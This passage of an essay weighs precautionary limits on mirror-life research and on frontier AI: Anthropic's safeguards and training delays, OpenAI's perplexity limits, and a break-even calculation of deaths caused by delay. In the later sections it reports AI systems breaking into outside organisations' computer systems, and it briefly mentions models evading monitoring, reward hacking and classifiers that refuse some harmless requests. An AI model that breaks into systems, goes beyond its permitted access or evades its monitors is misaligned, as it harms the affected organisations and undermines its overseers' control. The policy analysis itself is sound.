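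A rule about products is easier to check. *Mirror life* (2025), the Government Office for Science's published notes of the British meeting, distinguishes mirror components from anything that can copy itself and suggests limiting the length of mirror DNA. The limit would still permit aptamers, short strands that bind to a target and can act as drugs, but it would hamper attempts to store data in long strands of mirror DNA, which last longer than natural ones.

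The most disputed line concerns the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in every cell. A mirror ribosome might produce useful mirror proteins in quantity, but building one would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists consider this step a red line. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington said it might be one. Other participants pointed out that large technical hurdles may remain between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror cell.

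| Where work would stop | Who has proposed or considered it | What research it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any project that aims at a mirror organism | Adamala and colleagues | Projects with that goal, but no particular experiment |
| Anything mirror-image that can copy itself | Experts at the Government Office for Science meeting | Only the last stages |
| A complete mirror genome or set of proteins | Adamala and colleagues | Assembly of complete sets, but not work on single molecules |
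| Mirror DNA above a set length | Experts at the Government Office for Science meeting | Some data storage and other work with long strands |
| A mirror ribosome | Some scientists, according to WHO | A possible way to mass-produce mirror proteins |

It seems best to ban the synthesis of a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. This would stop research some steps short of a living mirror cell and still allow the known medical uses, which need only individual mirror molecules. Banning mirror ribosomes too would stop research earlier, but it might deprive patients of some drugs, and experts disagree about how much safety it would add.

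In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the sociologist John Evans and four colleagues propose that researchers agree on points where work toward mirror bacteria would pause for reassessment. They don't recommend a particular line, but a mirror ribosome could be one of these points, and a ban could come at a later one. They also warn against a vague rule covering anything that might someday help to build mirror bacteria, since all biochemistry produces such knowledge. Their model is human gene editing, where scientists may alter a patient's cells but may not make changes that the patient's children would inherit.

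Charo recalled that legislators in the 1990s, worried about cloned babies, often defined cloning so poorly that their bans covered ordinary laboratory work. People also use "mirror life" loosely for both molecules and organisms, so a careless law could easily ban drugs made from mirror molecules along with mirror bacteria.

None of these lines restricts research on synthetic cells with ordinary handedness, although progress there would also bring a mirror cell closer. Restricting that research would obstruct a large field of basic biology, and Adamala and colleagues say much of it does not directly help build a mirror bacterium. Because this leaves a gap in any set of rules about mirror molecules, Adamala and colleagues want the rules reviewed regularly.

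### Meetings and official advice since 2025

At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. At a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June, the chair of the institute's ethics committee said that nobody should pursue research to create mirror life. Scientists met again in Manchester in September, and at the end of that month the National Academies held a workshop in Washington, whose organisers did not seek a consensus.

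Official bodies have mostly given advice:

- The British meeting's notes, published in June 2025, call for international agreement to monitor research into self-replicating mirror cells. They are not government policy.
- Britain's main public research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders went further, either refusing to pay for research aimed at mirror life or telling grant holders to avoid enabling it.
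- UNESCO's bioethics committee called in a draft report for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Charo noted that nobody could enforce one.
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommends clear red lines and a dedicated global forum to set them.
- WHO concluded in February 2026 that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offered few foreseeable benefits. It pointed governments to its existing guidance on risky biology and did not choose a line.

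None of these documents makes it illegal to build a mirror bacterium. In July 2026 Kalra and colleagues urged the United States to commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so, and to work with China on shared restraint. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that another international conference took place in Singapore on 28 September. The following month, the Straits Times article was still calling for global rules and screening of DNA and RNA orders.

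### Would a mirror bacterium survive?

Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. Ellington argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would compete poorly with natural bacteria and that his colleagues had raised the alarm too early. A mirror bacterium would find less usable food, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness. The British experts added that the mismatch that hides a bacterium from the immune system might also prevent it from causing disease in the usual ways, such as invading cells. They did not know which effect would be larger.

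The usual reply is that a mirror bacterium would not need a special means of attack to do harm. The British notes compare it to a cancer, which does harm by taking up space, oxygen and nutrients, and add that even a little growth could be harmful. Adamala and colleagues accept that it would be worse at finding food but think that freedom from predators might outweigh this. Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so both sides are extrapolating from molecules and ordinary bacteria. The doubts make disaster less probable, but the risk is still not negligible, and the benefits of building the organism are too small to justify even a modest chance of mass extinction.

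The agreement among the meetings is weaker evidence than it looks because the meetings were not independent of the original report. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit advised by 11 of the *Science* authors, requested the National Academies workshop and convened the Paris and Manchester conferences. Two of the *Science* authors attended the British meeting. Opinion outside this group is less settled. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a poll of 125 people, including biosafety officers, scientists and congressional staff, who were notably uncertain about how risky mirror life would be. An independent check would need immunologists and ecologists who had no part in the original report.

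### The loss of useful chemistry

Chemists worry that a ban on mirror bacteria will spread to their work on mirror molecules. Mirror versions of the small proteins that animals use to fight bacteria might slow the evolution of antibiotic resistance, and other mirror molecules could be useful in sensors and new materials. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, said in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that scientists should consider the risks but "should not restrict research too early".

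This is a good reason to draw the line narrowly, and most supporters of a ban agree. WHO does not treat mirror molecules as a focus of concern. There is more disagreement about manufacturing. The British experts noted that chemists cannot yet make some promising molecules at scale, and that the prospect of doing so is a key reason for wanting a mirror organism. WHO replies that better chemical methods could meet medical needs. If those methods fall short, patients may wait longer for some drugs, so governments that support a ban have a reason to fund safer ways of making them.

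### Publicising the danger

Warning people about mirror bacteria also alerts malicious people that the bacteria might be worth building. But the idea was already public, and the National Science Foundation had openly funded work towards it. According to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the technical report warned that well-meaning research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody raised serious concerns. *Biological risk from the mirror world* also argues that people can avoid the threat only if they all know about it.

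These replies justify publishing the warning, but not every technical detail. After the bird flu experiments on ferrets, an American advisory board first recommended publishing the result but giving the exact mutations only to people who needed them. It later agreed that both papers could be published after revision. Something like the board's first proposal would suit mirror life, since the public can judge a ban without knowing how to make the bacteria. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments lead the communication, choose analogies carefully and prepare for misunderstandings.

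### The unilateralist's curse

Even if almost every scientist agrees to stop, one laboratory could go ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, and that person is often the one who has made a mistake.

Suppose that 20 laboratories are able to build a mirror bacterium and that doing so would be disastrous. Each judges the evidence separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the bacterium is safe, in which case it goes ahead. The chance that at least one does so is:

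1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If the laboratories instead voted and followed the majority, they would make the wrong decision only if at least 11 of them made the same mistake. The chance of that is about one in two billion if their errors are independent.

Glass gave Noema a realistic example in which nobody wants to do harm. A future drug company insists that its mirror organism is completely safe and asks the public to trust its containment.

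A voluntary norm helps by persuading optimists to defer to their colleagues. If nine out of ten laboratories that wrongly judged the bacterium safe held back anyway, each of the 20 laboratories would have a 0.5% chance of going ahead, and the total risk would fall from 64% to about 10%. But if they all made a new, independent decision every year, the risk would climb back to about 63% over ten years. A norm that holds for only a few years is therefore not enough when the harm is permanent.

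The norm seems to be holding so far. Two of the *Science* authors wrote in 2025 that they knew of no scientist still pursuing mirror life as a long-term goal. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article from May 2026, attributes this to five conditions. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into building the organism, the community was small, no government had tied its competitiveness to being first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. A company that decided mirror bacteria were profitable could undo several of these at once. Restrictions on public grants would not stop it, and Charo warned that funding conditions weaken as the government pays for less research.

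A norm also does not restrain someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply to Evans and colleagues, objects that their system of decision points works only for legitimate researchers. The best protection against everyone else is for the work to remain difficult and expensive. Few groups could attempt it at a cost of half a billion dollars, but the UN board expects the cost to fall as the technology improves. Monitoring purchases and preventing anyone from assembling complete sets of components would help keep the number of capable groups small. Kalra and colleagues want governments to start now on laws and treaties, because these take years to complete and would have to be in place before the first mirror organism exists.

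## AI companies that add safeguards and delay training before harm is proved

AI companies already sell the models they worry about, whereas biologists could propose a ban on mirror bacteria before anyone sold products made with them. AI companies also often find out what a model can do only after training it. A few have therefore written rules for cases in which their tests cannot show whether a new model is dangerous.

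### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, without knowing whether the model needed them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one must have stronger safeguards. The one that applied here concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, a model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical knowledge to make or use such weapons.

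Anthropic's policy required the safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* puts Claude Opus 4 in the second category. The company therefore needed evidence of safety to leave the safeguards off, whereas under a conventional rule it would have waited for evidence of danger before adding them.

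In Randall's terms, the threat is serious help with a weapon, the evidence is a failure to rule that out, and the remedy is a set of protections. This standard of evidence is very low, which is reasonable because the remedy is mild. The model still went on sale, and Anthropic could remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. If the remedy were a permanent ban, the same standard would stop almost any capable model, since no test can prove that an ability is absent.

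The developer now has to produce the evidence, but it also judges that evidence and can rewrite the rule. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3, the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publishing that definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic said it had ruled out any need for ASL-4 protections, but outsiders could hardly check that claim without a definition.

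A short delay is sometimes enough to test whether a suspected danger is real. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people might be able to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the launch, although the company was about to close an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion and its rivals were preparing their own releases. According to Infobae, the team tested the model for almost a week, found it less capable than they had feared and released it slightly late.

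OpenAI took a step like the one for Claude Opus 4 in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with a web browser and other software. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of danger as a precaution.

### What the safeguards cost

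Anthropic's new protections include classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block extended help with the weapons in question. The classifiers are not meant to stop other kinds of misuse or to hide single facts that anyone can look up. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. These controls include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, the speed limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

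The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier version cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A biologist whose harmless question is refused may be annoyed, but can usually look elsewhere.

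*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic began work on the safeguards early because it expected a model to reach the threshold soon. Security on this scale takes months to build, so a developer that waited for proof of danger would have had to choose between a long delay and an unprotected release. Even if Claude Opus 4 never needed the safeguards, Anthropic had them ready for later models.

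### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people to work with models available in mid-2025 or with only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with five in the internet group (almost 7%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

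This non-significant result does not show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.74 to 2.6.

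The trial is evidence against a very large effect. If AI had enabled half of the beginners to finish, the results would almost certainly have shown it. The fear that the chatbots of 2025 would turn complete novices into competent virologists was probably wrong.

But Anthropic's threshold concerned people with basic technical knowledge, who may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and using its advice. Newer models are also far more capable than those in the trial. The trial's results came out nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, so they cannot show that Anthropic's decision was unreasonable when it was made. If the results had been available then, they would have been some evidence for relaxing the protections, and the company's rule allowed it to do so.

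### From a weaker pledge to a call for slower progress

Adding safeguards to a finished model costs a company much less than not training it. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (*Time*, 2026) reported that the company would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued.

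The new pledge takes account of what rivals do, but it lets every company that thinks it is behind carry on, and the leading company decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, which it described in April as too dangerous for the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that an unauthorised group got access to the model the day Anthropic announced it. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of its several-month lead by keeping Mythos back from February to June.

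On 4 June Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on using AI models to develop new ones. Companies already use AI to write code and filter data. The extreme case is full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor and that successor builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. If this happened, safety researchers might have no time to examine one model before a more capable one replaced it. By the time the paper appeared, Anthropic had offered to slow down, but only if every rival did the same, so a single unwilling company could keep the pledge from taking effect.

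Amodei called for legislation that month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared politicians facing AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

Some of the feared behaviour then occurred on a small scale. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, and that Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. Google's incidents dated from May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after an inquiry by *The Wall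 Street Journal*.

None of these break-ins came close to ending civilisation. They were ordinary security failures that called for repairs because the harm had already happened, but they were also evidence that developers might fail to keep a more capable model within its limits. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company used the time for safety and security work, at a real competitive disadvantage. The statement does not specify what triggered the pause, how long it lasted, which research continued, what condition ended it, or whether any outside body checked it.

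On 12 September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must improve it more slowly. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic took the one step it could take alone, giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The essay did not stop any work, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared.

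OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had voiced safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI made the decision itself and applied it only to this model. Its existing products stayed on sale, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Of the steps companies took in 2026, this comes closest to the ordinary engineering rule that a product with unresolved safety problems does not ship.

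### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

By November there was outside evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. Most of that came from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. METR called the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

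On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several restrictions on Anthropic's own work, partly to gain time for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. It also proposed a longer waiting period for the law.

| Measure | What triggers it | What may continue | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in training the next model, from November to January | A wish to improve security and alignment first | Other research and sales of existing models | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress, after at least six weeks |
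| Pause in general release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse that are not yet good enough | Sales of models already released | Anthropic | Better filters |
| 14-day wait before a new model does capabilities research | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | Alignment, security and safety research | Anthropic | 14 days, which the company may lengthen |
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities | Safety research | A government agency, with help from outside evaluators | The end of the period, unless the agency extends it |

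A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to move more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that it was setting up new computing systems to protect its model weights from theft. Finishing such work before training a more capable model is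 sensible because that model will be more attractive to thieves and more dangerous if stolen.

The 14-day wait also gives people some chance to find any hidden flaw in a new model before the model helps to design its successor. But Amodei thinks the law should require at least 60 days. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, although the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

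Anthropic will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January, but it has not announced what would be satisfactory. Kent asked collider physicists to agree on an acceptable risk before they had a machine waiting to start, and his reason applies here too. In January, Anthropic's managers will be under pressure to decide that they have done enough, because their computers will be ready and their competitors will be at work.

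### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI proposed a limit on how capable models may become. In an essay of 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models read text in small pieces called tokens. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next, then over *N* tokens:

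log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Better predictions lower this loss. Researchers also call it the pretraining loss because it describes a model at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. After it upgraded a model that scored about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions came one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

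A good argument for including perplexity in a precautionary rule is that capability thresholds like Anthropic's protect only against dangers that somebody has thought to list. Such a list can be incomplete, as when the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere missed radiocarbon. A limit on perplexity would stop a developer before it entered unfamiliar territory, even if nobody could name the danger there.

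Under the proposal, developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He thinks time is short because AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI supported the idea in a statement of 30 November, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, which also gave no number for the first limit.

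In the commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes perplexity as one measure among others and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to limits based only on computing power, because companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Kaplan's figures support that point. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses that number in its definition of a frontier model.

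In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) presented Anthropic's own loss curve and explained why he would not base a limit on loss alone. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and can greatly improve it without changing its pretraining loss. The table compares four OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

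| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure once rules depended on it. A limit on pretraining might also lead them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score at the expense of what its developers want. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

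Kaplan would rather combine benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a new model helps build the next one. His case against using perplexity alone is strong, but OpenAI had proposed using it alongside other evaluations, so the two positions are compatible. A developer could agree to stop when either a model's loss or its benchmark score crosses a limit, which would count both gains from reinforcement learning and progress that no benchmark was designed to detect.

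The disagreement over the milestone may be harder to resolve. Kaplan accepts that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, monitoring could become harder just as a company approached the limit, and a rule that really required better monitoring might mean a long halt.

### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. Tech Trenches also criticizes Amodei's essay for mentioning no public log of which research used a new model during its 14-day wait.

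There is some independent reason to believe the delay was real. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the post accepts that the company changed something. But the prospectus does not show that the delay was as long as it needed to be, or that the company used the time well.

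Outside evaluators could record the planned starting date and Anthropic's conditions for going ahead, then report whether the company met them. They could also inspect the records of jobs that used a new model in its first two weeks. The company would have to give them real access but would not have to publish trade secrets. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but says the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would achieve much, because a company could write one that satisfied the law but revealed little.

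### Rivals, and an estimate of two to three days

A delay at one company does not bind the others. OpenAI complained in its November statement that it was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports that he thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that long.

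Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much the measures would slow AI down. He works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its model gives these median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
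| 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can keep improving their methods. A 14-day waiting period can postpone dangerous capabilities longer than the six-week delay does, because it restricts that research directly and applies again to each new model.

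These figures are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, and the estimate for the longer wait assumes the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. The figures are still a good answer to anyone who thinks the delay gives society much more time to prepare. But they measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive, so they are a poor reason for Anthropic to have skipped the security work. Fixing a weakness that would have let someone steal its next model may be worth the six weeks even if AI progress hardly slows.

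### Do the companies gain from caution?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so nobody can tell how much the announcement contributed to the rise. Investors evidently did not treat the six-week delay as a serious loss.

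Some critics suspect that the warnings are a business strategy. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the charge but concludes that Clark and Amodei believe what they say.

People can sincerely propose rules that also benefit them. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at the frontier, sparing small firms. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to pay for the same testing, evaluators and waiting time as established companies, with much less money. Lawmakers could reduce the established companies' advantage by providing free government testing.

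Unlike Parnas or the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, Anthropic both loses and gains from its caution. It lost part of its lead by holding Mythos back, but its reputation for safety attracts customers and recruits. Amodei says so openly, and describes a "race to the top" in which other companies copy safe practices to compete for staff. This self-interest is a good reason to have someone else check the safeguards, but it does not show that the warnings are false.

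### Governments and the law

Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Governments have mostly declined to replace it. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up, and has played down wider concerns about AI. Under his administration's agreement with leading companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies promise to police themselves.

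Trump's argument applies most to rules that would make the United States lose its lead. A 60- to 90-day wait might use up a sizeable part of a 6- to 12-month lead. Amodei answers that stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would slow China and give American companies time to be careful. Trump's argument is much weaker against testing and outside evaluators, which need not delay a model for long.

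Anthropic's proposals have also varied. On 16 October, *Politico* reported on a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to halt a model, and it would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. This would have put the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of the rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. In his November essay, Amodei instead proposed letting regulators block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. That law would be much more precautionary than the bill, but the essay contains no draft text or numbers for the thresholds.

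### The case for a full pause

Some critics think these measures are far too weak. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said Anthropic is not a safe company, and more than a hundred people joined a protest. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. He would resume only if those talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. He believes learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than any American lead, so he sees no way to get the risk very low without an international agreement.

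Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what to restrict. Amodei would block models that cross a capability threshold without better safeguards, so regulators would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power companies can use for AI research. Regulators could measure computing power more easily, and could act before there is a reliable science of AI safety. But a cap would restrict harmless research along with dangerous research, and companies could partly get around it by using their computers more efficiently.

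Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI similarly promises that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

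The argument about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one company or country, but it applies much less to an agreement that includes China. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause if everyone joined it. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such AI safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Anthropic had a written rule to follow when it was unsure about Claude Opus 4. But its promise to stop altogether takes effect only if its leaders change their minds, and the company has not said what evidence would persuade them.

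## How long to delay advanced AI

Amodei wants a wait of two or three months for each powerful new model, while Lifland would slow AI research for years. An objection to both proposals is that delay kills people. The delays to Golden Rice and the closure of Japan's reactors show that it can, and delaying AI could lead to far more deaths if AI would help cure most diseases.

### Delay as a cause of death

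*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Critics often compare it to playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously. If superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, a permanent ban would deny everyone now alive that chance.

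The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, is more concerned about bad regulation. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) warns that the principle could distort regulators' priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation. It recommends rules for particular uses of AI rather than general ones. Such rules suit a medical chatbot or a hiring program, where regulators can see who might be hurt. They offer much less protection against a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone has put it to use.

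### A break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay costs 30 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive, so the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than:

30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points

The number of deaths each year is well known, but the other inputs are not. The table changes one of them at a time.

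| Change to the example | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| AI would prevent 90% of deaths | 0.675 |
| AI would prevent 10% of deaths | 0.075 |
| Count years of life, with 10 years gained per prevented death and 40 lost per person in an extinction | 0.094 |
| Count 100 billion people, most of them not yet born | 0.03 |
| Count everyone who might ever live, using an estimate Bostrom made in 2003 | 0.0000001 |

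The moral choice of whether to include everyone who might ever live affects the recommended delay far more than any of the other assumptions. Including them changes the delay by a factor of almost four million, while uncertainty about medicine changes it by a factor of nine.

The next most important input is how much a year's delay would reduce the risk from AI, which is the starting risk multiplied by the share of it that a year of safety work removes. If the risk starts at 10% and a year's work removes a tenth of it, the gain is 1 percentage point, well above the break-even point of 0.375. If the risk starts at 1%, or a year's work removes only a hundredth of it, the gain is 0.1 points and the delay loses more lives than it saves. Each further year removes less risk because less remains. In the first example, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls below 3.75%, which takes a little over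 nine years.

A small benefit is enough to justify a short delay. If Anthropic's six-week training delay sets medical benefits back by the two to three days that Lifland estimated for dangerous capabilities, it causes roughly 160,000 to 250,000 additional deaths. It saves as many lives in expectation if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.002 to 0.003 percentage points.

### Whether future people count

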